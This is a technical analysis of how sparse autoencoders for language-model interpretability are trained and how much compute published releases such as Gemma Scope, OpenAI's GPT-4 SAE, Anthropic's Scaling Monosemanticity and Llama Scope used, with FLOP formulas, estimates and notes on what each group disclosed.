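# Compute accounting in published large-scale sparse autoencoder releases

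## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and what the training costs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to make that activity readable. Given a vector of numbers from inside the model, the SAE rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, and some do. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports directions for profanity and for text inside quotation marks in SAEs for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

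Interpretability researchers earlier tried to interpret individual neurons, but found that many respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap. An SAE has more room for these concepts because its dictionary can hold hundreds of times more entries than the original vector has dimensions.

Large dictionaries take a lot of compute to train. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes a suite of more than 400 SAEs released together by Google DeepMind, and puts its compute at over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Judging such a figure requires knowing how much compute a single training run should take and what else the figure includes.

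### What the network computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of $d$ numbers for every token, the activation vector. In Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about 9 billion parameters, $d$ is 3,584, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024). An SAE takes in one such vector, $x$, and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

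$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the $d$ numbers into $n$ numbers, where $n$, the width of the SAE, is much larger than $d$. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets nearly all of them to zero. Each of the $n$ hidden units is a latent (some papers say "feature"), and the matching column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The decoder adds the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its entry in $z$, to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The $b$ terms are learned offsets.

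Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

The squared distance measures how badly the SAE reconstructs its input, and $S(z)$ measures how much of the dictionary it uses. Raising the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ lowers L0, the average number of latents active on a token, but makes the reconstruction worse. Nobody knows the right trade-off beforehand, so groups usually train the same SAE at several values of $\lambda$, which greatly increases the total training compute.

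The main variants differ in $\sigma$ and $S$. The ReLU SAE sets negative entries to zero and penalises the sum of the rest, which also shrinks the activations it should keep. The TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the others, so L0 equals $k$ by construction and the SAE needs no sparsity penalty. The JumpReLU SAE zeroes every entry below a threshold learned for each latent and penalises the number of non-zero entries directly. The Gated SAE uses separate computations to determine which latents are active and how strongly.

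Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and collect its activation vectors. They shuffle the vectors and feed them to the SAE in batches. For each batch, the SAE reconstructs the vectors, a backward pass computes how the loss would change with each weight, and an optimiser (nearly always Adam) adjusts the weights slightly. The Gemma Scope runs used batches of 4,096 tokens and between 4 and 16 billion tokens per SAE. Training on 8 billion tokens takes almost two million steps at that batch size.

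### What one training run costs

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single multiplication or addition. The encoder and decoder matrices hold $nd$ numbers each, so the SAE has about $2nd$ parameters. Multiplying a vector by the encoder takes $nd$ multiplications and about as many additions, or $2nd$ FLOP. The decoder takes another $2nd$. The forward pass therefore costs $4nd$ per token. By the usual rule the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass, which brings the total to $12nd$ per token, and for $T$ tokens:

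$$C \approx 12\,n\,d\,T$$

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression from the rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter per example. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) states only that compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps when the input length and other settings are fixed. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, the expression gives 5.6×10⁹ FLOP per token, or 4.5×10¹⁹ FLOP for a run of 8 billion tokens.

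The factor of 12 is slightly too high. It counts six matrix products of $2nd$ each, which Mudide and colleagues list as the encoder and decoder forward passes, the gradients of the two weight matrices, the gradient of the latents, and the gradient of the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$. The last product can be avoided. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that a network's first layer needs no gradient for its input, because there is nothing before it to train, so its backward pass takes only as much compute as its forward pass. The first layer is a small share of most networks, but it is half of an SAE. The offset comes before the encoder and does need a gradient, but Gao and colleagues compute it with very little extra work by summing over the batch before they multiply. A strict count is therefore $10nd$.

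Some papers use the strict count. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) compares 16 SAEs, one for each layer of the small open research model Pythia 1B, with 6 SAEs that each serve a group of layers. The two compute totals differ by 6.7×10¹⁸ FLOP. Dividing that by the ten fewer SAEs and a billion tokens each gives $10nd$ per token, with $n$ = 32,768 and $d$ = 2,048. Comparing a $10nd$ figure from one paper with a $12nd$ figure from another would show a 17% reduction in compute that comes only from the difference in counting.

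Other omissions are mostly tiny. *Circuits Updates* and *Gemma Scope* both describe training with Adam, whose update takes about 18 FLOP per parameter by Epoch AI's count. The update happens only once per batch, so with 4,096 tokens in the batch it adds less than 0.1%. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the FLOP count of the loss for sparse coding, a related method. In the notation used above, it is $2d + n$ per token, or about 138,000 FLOP for the Gemma SAE, compared with 5.6 billion. The offsets and the activation function add FLOP of the same order of magnitude as the loss.

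Three things can change the total by more than that. An auxiliary loss against dead latents (latents that have stopped activating, typically for 10 million tokens or more) adds about 10% in the setup of Gao and colleagues. The formula is a dense count, so it includes multiplications by all the zeros in $z$, and software that skips them can in principle cut compute as much as sixfold. The formula also assumes an SAE attached to one place in the model. For designs that span several layers at once, compute and memory rise with the number of layers, a difficulty that the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) reports for DeepMind's later suite.

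### A check against Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues give one timing precise enough to test the formula. Eight TPUv3 chips, Google's processors for neural networks, train an SAE of width 131,072 on one batch in 45 milliseconds, at a model FLOP utilization of about 50.8%. Model FLOP utilization is the number of operations the training step requires in theory, divided by the number the chips could perform in the same time at full speed. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* page lists a peak of 123 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 984 trillion for eight.

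With $d$ = 3,584, the formula gives 12 × 131,072 × 3,584 × 4,096, or about 2.3×10¹³ FLOP per batch. At 45 milliseconds per batch, that is 513 trillion FLOP per second, or 52.1% of the peak. Rounding in the 45-millisecond figure could explain about half a percentage point of the difference from 50.8%.

The match is good, though a little less conclusive than it looks. The timing comes without the name of the model or of the site inside it, and $d$ depends on both. At the attention site of Gemma 2 9B, for example, the SAE takes in the joined outputs of 16 attention heads with 256 numbers each, so $d$ is 4,096. The utilization that each combination would imply is easy to work out:

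| Where the vectors come from | $d$ | Utilization at $12nd$ | Utilization at $10nd$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, main stream | 2,304 | 33.5% | 27.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, main stream or MLP output | 3,584 | 52.1% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, attention | 4,096 | 59.6% | 49.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B, main stream | 4,608 | 67.0% | 55.9% |

Two entries are near 50.8%, the $12nd$ count at 3,584 and the strict $10nd$ count at 4,096. The $12nd$ reading seems more likely because 3,584 is the activation length at most sites of the 9B model and fits the storage example that Lieberum and colleagues give for that model. Either way, the formula's result is within about a fifth of DeepMind's own count.

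However, the numerator of this kind of utilization figure is a calculated FLOP count, so the agreement shows that the Gemma Scope team counted roughly as the formula does. The timing gives only an upper limit on what the hardware executed. At full speed, eight chips can perform 4.4×10¹³ FLOP in 45 milliseconds, a little under twice the formula's figure.

The listed peak is for bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but Gemma Scope reports training in 32-bit precision. Google Cloud describes the chip's matrix units as working primarily in bfloat16, so the chips most likely stored the SAE's numbers in 32 bits and multiplied them in 16. Full 32-bit multiplication would have a lower peak, so reaching half of the bfloat16 peak with it would be surprisingly fast.

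### The costs of a whole release

The formula prices one run of one SAE. A group that publishes a suite pays for a good deal more:

- Activation generation is the cost of running the language model on text to produce the vectors. A single pass through the model yields vectors for every layer, so this cost need not grow with the number of SAEs. Ghilardi and colleagues accordingly count it once and then add the cost of one SAE for each layer.
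- Released runs are the training runs whose SAEs the group published. Here $12ndT$ applies directly, summed over the suite.
- Tuning runs serve to choose a setting, such as the learning rate, the width or the sparsity coefficient, and their SAEs stay unpublished.
- Abandoned configurations are methods or settings that the group tried and dropped.
- Failed runs are those lost to divergence (the loss blowing up), a bug or a crash.
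- Evaluation means measuring the finished SAEs, for instance by putting their reconstructions back into the language model and seeing how much worse it predicts text.

Development compute is the sum of everything on this list except evaluation. Search cost is the part of development compute used for tuning runs, abandoned configurations and failed runs.

Whether a training run counts as a released run or a tuning run depends on what a group chooses to publish. Gemma Scope contains over 2,000 SAEs, with several sparsity levels for each combination of model, site and width. The headline number of "more than 400" counts each combination once. If DeepMind had released only one SAE per combination, the total training compute would have been the same, but the runs for the other SAEs would have counted as tuning.

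Evaluation usually takes far fewer FLOPs than training. The standard Gemma Scope metrics use 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2 million tokens per SAE, compared with at least 4 billion for training. Evaluation can still cost thousands of dollars if a commercial language model writes and scores explanations for the latents, as Ghilardi and colleagues note. A count of the SAE's own operations doesn't include this expense.

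### FLOP, chip-hours, money and storage

A FLOP count measures the arithmetic a project requires, while chip-hours measure the processor time it uses. Epoch AI's guide to estimating training compute converts chip time to FLOP by multiplying it by peak speed and by utilization, which is often a guess. Based on the Gemma Scope timing, the 8-billion-token run discussed above takes about 24 hours on eight chips, or 195 chip-hours. At 30% utilization, the value in Epoch AI's worked example, the same arithmetic would take about 340 chip-hours.

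Utilization also varies with the model's design. Lieberum and colleagues found that for small SAEs, moving data onto the chip takes longer than the update, so a narrow SAE uses more chip time per FLOP than its size suggests. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares language-model architectures, found that its new design took longer to train than expected from its FLOP count, so it reports GPU-hours separately.

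In 32-bit precision each number takes four bytes, so saved activations occupy $4dT$ bytes per site, regardless of the SAE's width $n$. Suppose one group trains an SAE with 16,384 latents on each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, and another trains a single SAE with 1,048,576 latents on one layer, both on 8 billion tokens. By the compute formula, the wide SAE needs about 3.6×10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1.5 times the 2.4×10²⁰ that the 42 narrow ones need together. If both groups save their activations to disk, the wide SAE needs about 104 tebibytes and the narrow ones need 42 times as much, about 4.3 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes). The narrow SAEs could also take more chip-hours than the wide one, if they run at less than about two thirds of its utilization.

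A dollar total combines all of this at prices that differ between buyers and over time. Using more of one resource can also lower that total by saving another, as when a group pays for disks to avoid running the language model twice. Chip-hours from different hardware can't be added directly. DeepMind trained most of Gemma Scope on TPUv3 chips but used the newer TPUv5p for some SAEs, especially the widest, so a single chip-hour total for the suite would mix two units and couldn't be converted into FLOP or dollars without the split between them.

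## What Gemma Scope's compute figure covers

In the paper that introduced Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues write that they used "over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3", but they don't say which runs they counted. The version they published at a workshop in November 2024 repeats the phrase without defining it. OpenAI put GPT-3's training compute at 3.14×10²³ FLOP, so 20% of it is about 6.3×10²² FLOP.

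That number could cover the released runs alone or all development compute. The difference matters to anyone planning a similar suite or wondering how much compute it takes to search for good settings. The paper gives enough detail to estimate the compute for the released runs separately, and that estimate shows how much of the 20% is left for other runs.

### The cost of one SAE per table entry

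Lieberum and colleagues list every combination of model, width, site and layer in the suite, with the number of training tokens for each. Most of the SAEs are trained on one of three sites in a layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the layer's feed-forward block), and the residual stream (the main activations running through the model). The list also includes transcoders for the 2B model. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input.

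The formula $C \approx 12\,n\,d\,T$ gives the cost of each entry. The largest group is the 9B model at width 131,072, with SAEs at all three sites of all 42 layers. The activation vectors at the three sites have lengths of 4,096, 3,584 and 3,584, which add up to 11,264 per layer and 473,088 for the whole model. With 8 billion tokens per SAE, the group costs

$$12 \times 131{,}072 \times 473{,}088 \times 8\times10^{9} \approx 5.95\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

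The same calculation for the other groups uses vector lengths of 2,304 for the 2B model (2,048 at its attention site, which has 8 heads of 256 numbers each) and 4,608 for the 27B model. For each entry, the table below gives the compute for one SAE at a single sparsity level.

| Model | Width | Layers and sites | Entries | Tokens per SAE | FLOP (×10²⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 16,384 | all layers, three sites, plus transcoders | 104 | 4 billion | 1.83 |
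| 2B | 65,536 | all layers, three sites | 78 | 8 billion | 10.89 |
| 2B | 32,768 to 524,288, four widths | layer 12, residual | 4 | 8 billion | 2.10 |
| 2B | 1,048,576 | three layers, residual | 3 | 16 billion | 13.92 |
| 9B | 16,384 | all layers, three sites | 126 | 4 billion | 3.72 |
| 9B | 131,072 | all layers, three sites | 126 | 8 billion | 59.53 |
| 9B | 32,768 to 524,288, four widths | layer 20, residual | 4 | 8 billion | 3.04 |
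| 9B | 1,048,576 | three layers, residual | 3 | 16 billion | 21.65 |
| 27B | 131,072 | three layers, residual | 3 | 8 billion | 1.74 |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | 16,384 and 131,072 | three layers, residual | 6 | 4 or 8 billion | 1.44 |
| Total | | | 457 | | 119.9 |

The total is 1.2×10²² FLOP, or 3.8% of GPT-3's training compute. So the 20% can't refer to one run for each of the "more than 400" SAEs in the main count, unless something else used four times as much compute as those runs.

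The compute is very unevenly spread across the SAEs. The 9B SAEs of width 131,072 account for half of it. The six entries with about a million latents account for another 30%, because they are the widest and train on the most tokens. The 230 entries of width 16,384 in the two base models account for less than 5%. An error in the number of million-latent SAEs would therefore change the total much more than the same error in the number of narrow SAEs.

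### How many sparsity levels each entry has

Without the transcoders there are 431 entries, so a release of "over 2,000" SAEs means an average of at least 4.6 sparsity levels per entry. The table below shows how the total changes with the number of levels, assuming it is the same for every entry. It also gives the strict count of $10nd$.

| Levels per entry | Released SAEs | FLOP at $12nd$ | Share of GPT-3 at $12nd$ | Share of GPT-3 at $10nd$ |
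|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,293 | 3.6×10²² | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 1,724 | 4.8×10²² | 15.3% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 2,155 | 6.0×10²² | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| 6 | 2,586 | 7.2×10²² | 22.9% | 19.1% |
| 7 | 3,017 | 8.4×10²² | 26.7% | 22.3% |

Three or four levels would give fewer than 2,000 SAEs, so the released count rules them out. Five levels give just under 20%, and six give more.

Google's repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, allow a better estimate because they have one folder for each SAE, named after its measured L0. The 9B model usually seems to have six SAEs for each combination of site, layer and width. For example, at width 131,072, *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* has six for the residual stream at layer 36, with L0 from 10 to 180, and *gemma-scope-9b-pt-mlp* has six for the MLP output at layer 28.

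At the attention site, the number of SAEs can be checked against file sizes. Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-att* has six SAEs of width 16,384 at layer 24, which take up 3.22 gigabytes. An SAE of that width on vectors of length 4,096 has two matrices of 67 million numbers each. Together they take up 0.54 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Six such SAEs take up 3.22 gigabytes, which confirms that the vector length at this site is 4,096. Google lists 29 gigabytes for all of layer 24, and the remainder is the size of six SAEs of width 131,072. It lists 28.5 gigabytes for layer 9, which fits six SAEs of width 131,072 and five of width 16,384.

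The 2B model mostly has five sparsity levels. In Google's listing, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* has five SAEs at layer 16 with width 65,536, and *gemma-scope-2b-pt-mlp* has five at layer 22 with width 16,384. A residual-stream folder at layer 2 has six, but two have L0 values of 141 and 142 and may be the same SAE uploaded twice. For the instruction-tuned 9B model, *gemma-scope-9b-it-res* has five at layer 31, and it also has five at layer 9 for the narrower width.

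If the other layers follow the same pattern, with six levels for the 9B base model and five for everything else, the released runs used 6.9×10²² FLOP, or 21.9% of GPT-3's training compute. That fits "over 20%" without counting unreleased runs. The same assumption gives about 2,400 SAEs, in line with "over 2,000". With the strict $10nd$ count, the total falls to 5.7×10²² FLOP, or 18.2%.

One exception to the pattern is layer 20 of the 9B model, where DeepMind trained SAEs of many widths to study how latents split as the dictionary grows. Google lists eight levels there for width 131,072. Assuming eight levels for all widths up to 524,288 at that layer adds only 0.2 percentage points.

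The million-latent SAEs are the bigger source of uncertainty. Lieberum and colleagues trained them with a different range of λ from the other SAEs at those layers, so they may also have a different number of levels. Each additional level for all six entries adds 1.1 percentage points to the estimate for the whole suite, which falls to 18.9% with three levels each and rises to 24.6% with eight.

### A second figure for the same suite

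DeepMind's announcement of the release uses another yardstick. There, Lieberum and colleagues put the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, leaving out the cost of distillation labels. (Gemma 2 9B learned partly by imitating a larger model's predictions, and those predictions are the labels.)

Gemma 2 9B has 9.24 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 4.4×10²³ FLOP. 15% of that is 6.7×10²² FLOP, or 21.2% of GPT-3's training compute. The estimate for the released runs, 6.9×10²² FLOP, would be 15.5% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute.

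The second figure is useful mainly because "over 20%" sets no upper limit. A total twice as large would still fit "over 20%" but not "about 15%". If the team had used as much compute on tuning runs as on released runs and counted both, the total would have been about 31% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute and 44% of GPT-3's. Either the published figures leave out most tuning runs, or those runs used little compute compared with the released ones.

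The two figures agree on the size of the total, but this is little evidence of which runs it includes. The same team published both figures and probably calculated them by dividing one total by the compute of two different reference models.

The figure is also too small to have been calculated from chip-hours at the chips' full speed. That method ignores utilization, which was about 51% in DeepMind's one published timing, and would put the released runs alone at roughly 43% of GPT-3's compute.

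### How much room is left for tuning runs

If DeepMind's total had reached 25% of GPT-3's compute, Lieberum and colleagues would probably have written "a quarter". Taking 25% as a ceiling gives a rough limit on how much unreleased work the figure can include. If the released runs' compute is estimated at $12nd$, unreleased work accounts for at most 1×10²² FLOP, about 14% of the released runs' compute, and possibly none.

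The strict count leaves more room for other compute. Under it, the released runs fall about 5.5×10²¹ FLOP short of 20%, so something else would have to add at least 10% to their compute and could add up to 37%. Either tuning runs or two more sparsity levels for the million-latent SAEs could fill the gap. The Gemma Scope timing fits $12nd$ better but doesn't exclude the strict count.

Readers can't tell from the total whether DeepMind included activation generation. Running the Gemma models once over all the training text would take about 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.3% of GPT-3's compute, which is less than one extra sparsity level at the widest width would add.

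DeepMind did make tuning runs. The paper mentions sweeps over the bandwidth, a setting used to train the JumpReLU thresholds, and SAEs from a few tuning runs even reached the public repository. The paper gives a learning rate of 7×10⁻⁵ for "all training runs", but a contributor called Aric took down SAEs that DeepMind had trained with other learning rates, in a change titled *Removing SAEs with LR != 7e-5*. According to the discussion of that change, these SAEs "were not meant to be released", and only the suite with many widths was affected. So "all training runs" must mean the runs that DeepMind intended to release. The compute figure may also cover only those runs, but the wording of the learning-rate sentence is weak evidence for that.

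These stray runs are too small to show up in the total. One of the SAEs that Aric proposed to remove in *Delete layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_427* has 16,384 latents. If it trained for the usual 4 billion tokens, it took 2.8×10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of one percent of GPT-3's compute. Even an extra set of SAEs at layer 20, one for each width from 16,384 to 524,288, would use only 0.1% of GPT-3's compute. Training such a set at ten learning rates would use about one percent, and the published figure would look the same whether or not it included those runs.

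A percentage of GPT-3's training compute is therefore a poor measure of how much tuning DeepMind did. Many tuning runs on one layer, or on narrow SAEs, can use little compute compared with training a suite that covers every layer. A similar amount of tuning would be a much larger share of total compute for a group that released only a handful of SAEs.

### The figures next to it count different things

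Most of the other totals the paper gives alongside the compute figure count just one SAE per entry in the suite's table. The widths in that table add up to about 34 million latents, which matches the paper's "more than 30 million". The same entries have about 224 billion parameters, which matches "hundreds of billions", while all sparsity levels together would have about 1.3 trillion. The compute figure, however, only makes sense if it covers every sparsity level.

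Dividing 20% of GPT-3's compute by 431 SAEs gives about 1.5×10²⁰ FLOP each, which overestimates the compute used to train a released SAE. The average released run used about 2.7×10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a fifth of that. A group that wants one SAE per layer and already knows its sparsity level would need far less than 1.5×10²⁰ FLOP per layer, but a group that has to find the right level would need several runs per layer and may use close to that amount.

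### What Gemma Scope 2 discloses

In December 2025 DeepMind released a larger suite for Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports over 1 trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times the roughly 20 pebibytes of activations saved for the first suite. The announcement gives no FLOP total, chip-hours or comparison with a language model's training. Neither does the technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), or the team's post, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

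The technical paper does have a detailed table of the suite, which covers five model sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at the same three sites as before, with two widths (16,384 and 262,144) and two sparsity levels, as well as transcoders with and without a direct linear path from input to output. Four layers of each model have more widths and sparsity levels, and some of these come with extra copies trained from different random seeds. Everything in the table also has a version fine-tuned for the chat model of the same size.

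The table does not give the number of training tokens, so the test that worked for the first suite cannot be completed. The compute per token is easy to calculate, however. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, for example, has 26 layers and an activation vector of 1,152 numbers. The residual-stream SAEs that cover all layers of that model therefore take 2×10¹¹ FLOP per training token. Training them on 8 billion tokens would take 1.6×10²¹ FLOP, or 0.5% of GPT-3's compute, and training them on 1 billion would take an eighth of that.

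Other details narrow the range a little. McDougall and colleagues raise the sparsity coefficient gradually over the first 50,000 steps, with 4,096 tokens per step, so a full run must use at least 200 million tokens. The storage figure of 110 petabytes suggests an upper end. According to Google's published model configurations, the three sites in all layers of the five base models produce about 1.86 million numbers per token. If each number takes 32 bits, 110 petabytes would hold about 15 billion tokens for each model. The true token count could be lower if DeepMind also saved separate inputs for the transcoders or data from the chat models, or higher if it stored the numbers in 16 bits.

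For the 27B model, the compute estimate depends heavily on the number of training tokens. The model has 62 layers and a vector length of 5,376 (4,096 at the attention site), so the SAEs that cover all layers of its base version have about 1.03 trillion parameters in total. Training each on 200 million tokens would take 0.4% of GPT-3's compute, while 15 billion tokens each would take 29%. McDougall and colleagues say they largely kept the training method of the first suite. With that suite's token counts (4 billion for the narrow SAEs and 8 billion for the wide ones), training would take about 15%. That would be roughly 70% of the compute used for all the released Gemma 2 runs, and it covers only one part of the new suite on one of its five model sizes. The new suite very likely took more compute than the old one, but DeepMind has not disclosed how much more.

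The parameter total is also hard to use. The all-layer SAEs for the 27B base model alone exceed 1 trillion parameters, without counting transcoders, chat versions or smaller models, so "over 1 trillion" is either a very loose lower limit or, as in the first suite, a count of one SAE per entry. Counting one sparsity level for the all-layer SAEs on the five base models also gives about 1.03 trillion.

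Some of the new suite doesn't fit the $12nd$ formula. For the two smallest models, DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent that reads from one layer can help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A model with 26 layers has 351 combinations of input and output layer, compared with 26 for separate transcoders. McDougall and colleagues report that the plain FLOP count of their multi-layer designs grows with the square of the number of layers. With software that skips inactive latents, the effective count grows roughly linearly. Anyone publishing a total would have to state which count they used.

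The multi-layer models also involve shared compute, because DeepMind started their training from the weights of finished single-layer SAEs and transcoders, which shortened it. How much compute a multi-layer model takes therefore depends on whether the single-layer runs are counted. DeepMind was releasing the single-layer models anyway, so using their weights took almost no extra compute. A group that wanted only the multi-layer model would have to train the single-layer ones first, or download them.

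McDougall and colleagues say more about the methods they dropped than about compute. They first tried to build the multi-layer models by joining single-layer ones, but found that latents from different layers often represented the same concept. They replaced this with a method that skips latents too similar to ones it has already picked. They also tried BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents across a batch, but write that the final release includes only JumpReLU SAEs.

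It isn't clear how many of the BatchTopK runs count as abandoned. According to the same appendix, the team typically trained multi-layer models with BatchTopK and converted them to JumpReLU afterwards. If so, some of those runs produced released models, and only the BatchTopK experiments on single-layer SAEs count as search compute. The paper doesn't report the number of runs, widths or tokens for either group.

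## What OpenAI, Anthropic, Llama Scope and later releases disclose

DeepMind published enough about Gemma Scope for an outsider to estimate the compute of its released runs as $12ndT$, where $n$ is the number of latents, $d$ is the length of the activation vector and $T$ is the number of training tokens. Most other groups leave out at least one of these values. OpenAI withholds $d$ for its largest SAE, and Anthropic withholds both $d$ and $T$. Anyone can look up $d$ for open models, but the two largest suites outside Google were released without $T$. A few later papers give FLOP or GPU-hours, but only for single runs.

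### OpenAI: compute as a fraction of GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4 for 40 billion tokens. They don't give its cost in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars. Their scaling plot has a compute axis, but the unit is a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which OpenAI has never published. The version of the paper from the 2025 ICLR conference keeps this unit. The fitted curve is

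$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Here $L$ is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, and $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. The 0.09 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of it may be noise with no structure for an SAE to learn. The 0.056 is the additional error the curve predicts at $C = 1$, for an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4. The curve gives an error of 0.41 at a billionth of GPT-4's compute and 0.24 at a hundred-thousandth.

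The exponent is so small that ten times the compute removes only about 18% of the error above 0.09, and halving that excess takes roughly 3,800 times the compute.

Converting the curve to FLOP requires GPT-4's own total, $G$. If $F = GC$ is the SAE's compute in FLOP, the curve becomes

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\,G^{0.084}\,F^{-0.084}$$

Changing $G$ changes the coefficient but not the exponent. The plot therefore shows how fast the error falls as compute grows, but not how many FLOP any point took. Estimating compute from a known error is unreliable even with a good guess at $G$, because the constants in the fit are rounded and, near the right-hand end of the axis, lowering the error by 0.01 takes 2.3 times the compute.

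The size of the 16-million-latent run is a better starting point. If "16 million" means $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, the usual dense count gives

$$F \approx 12 \times 16{,}777{,}216 \times 4\times10^{10} \times d \approx 8.1\times10^{18}\,d\ \text{FLOP}.$$

OpenAI's software skips inactive latents everywhere except in the encoder's forward pass ($2nd$ FLOP per token), so the run took at least $1.3\times10^{18}\,d$ FLOP. The table below gives both counts for three assumed values of $d$: 12,288, which is the vector length of GPT-3, and values one third lower and one third higher.

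| Assumed $d$ | Lower limit ($2nd$) | Dense count ($12nd$) | Dense count as a share of GPT-3's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.1×10²² | 6.6×10²² | 21% |
| 12,288 | 1.6×10²² | 9.9×10²² | 32% |
| 16,384 | 2.2×10²² | 1.3×10²³ | 42% |

If its vectors are as long as GPT-3's, this one SAE has a dense count about 1.4 times that of all the released Gemma Scope runs together, but its lower limit is about a quarter of the Gemma Scope estimate. A comparison of the two releases therefore depends on whether multiplications by zero are counted.

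The curve was probably fitted to much smaller runs than this one. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are around 2×10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right and $d$ is 12,288, this run used between 0.08% and 0.5% of GPT-4's compute, while the labels on the plot's axis stop at 0.001%. Gao and colleagues also say they lacked the compute to train this SAE until its error stopped falling.

Gao and colleagues also report that replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions makes GPT-4 predict text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The 10% figure measures how much the reconstructions degrade GPT-4's predictions, not how much compute it took to train the SAE.

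Gao and colleagues don't say how long a training step took or which chips they used. They split the SAE into 512 parts and used batches of 131,072 tokens, which makes about 305,000 training steps. They estimate that a naive version of their software could be ten times slower at the largest scale. OpenAI published a viewer for this SAE's latents, along with code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2. OpenAI's largest run counts as released only because the paper reports its results.

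### Anthropic: no vector length and no token count

Anthropic disclosed even less about its best-known SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs have widths of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432. For safety and competitive reasons, the team withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots.

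Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for the widest SAE to minimise its loss within a fixed compute budget, but they disclose neither the budget nor the number of steps. Training that SAE takes $4.0\times10^{8}\,d$ FLOP per token by the dense count. If $d$ were 8,192, which is again only an assumption, each billion tokens would take about 1% of GPT-3's training compute. A run on 4 billion tokens would then use much less compute than the whole Gemma Scope suite, and a run on 40 billion would use more.

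The relative compute of the three SAEs is a little clearer, because all three take the same vectors as input and $d$ cancels out. If the widest SAE trained for at least as many tokens as each of the other two, it took at least 86% of their combined compute.

The scaling-law results allow a rough guess at how much more compute the widest SAE took than the narrowest. Templeton and colleagues found that as the compute budget grows, the best number of latents rises somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. The widest SAE has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest. If both had the best number of latents and steps for their budgets, the widest trained for more steps, but fewer than 32 times as many. It would then have taken between 32 and about 1,000 times as much compute, probably towards the upper end. The team says it used this analysis to set the number of steps only for the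 widest SAE, so this assumption may not hold for the narrowest.

In May 2026 Anthropic reposted the work as a preprint. The sections on the experiments and scaling laws are worded almost the same as in the 2024 web version and still have no vector length, token count or compute total.

Templeton and colleagues think that finding all of the model's features, in every layer, could take more compute than training the model did, because they expect the model to have far more features than they found. This forecast is a reason to look for methods that need less compute, but it doesn't indicate how much compute the three SAEs took.

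### Open models without token counts

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest counterpart to Gemma Scope from outside Google. Its 256 SAEs, trained on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, cover 32 layers, four positions per layer (one of them for transcoders) and two widths, 32,768 and 131,072. The vector length is 4,096 throughout, so training the whole suite takes 1.03×10¹² FLOP per token. Each billion tokens therefore takes about a third of a percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

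The first version of the Llama Scope paper, from October 2024, doesn't give the number of training tokens, the GPU-hours or the total FLOPs. He, Shu and colleagues raise the learning rate over the first 10,000 steps and lower it over the final 20% of training, but readers can't calculate the number of tokens from this schedule without a batch size and a total number of steps.

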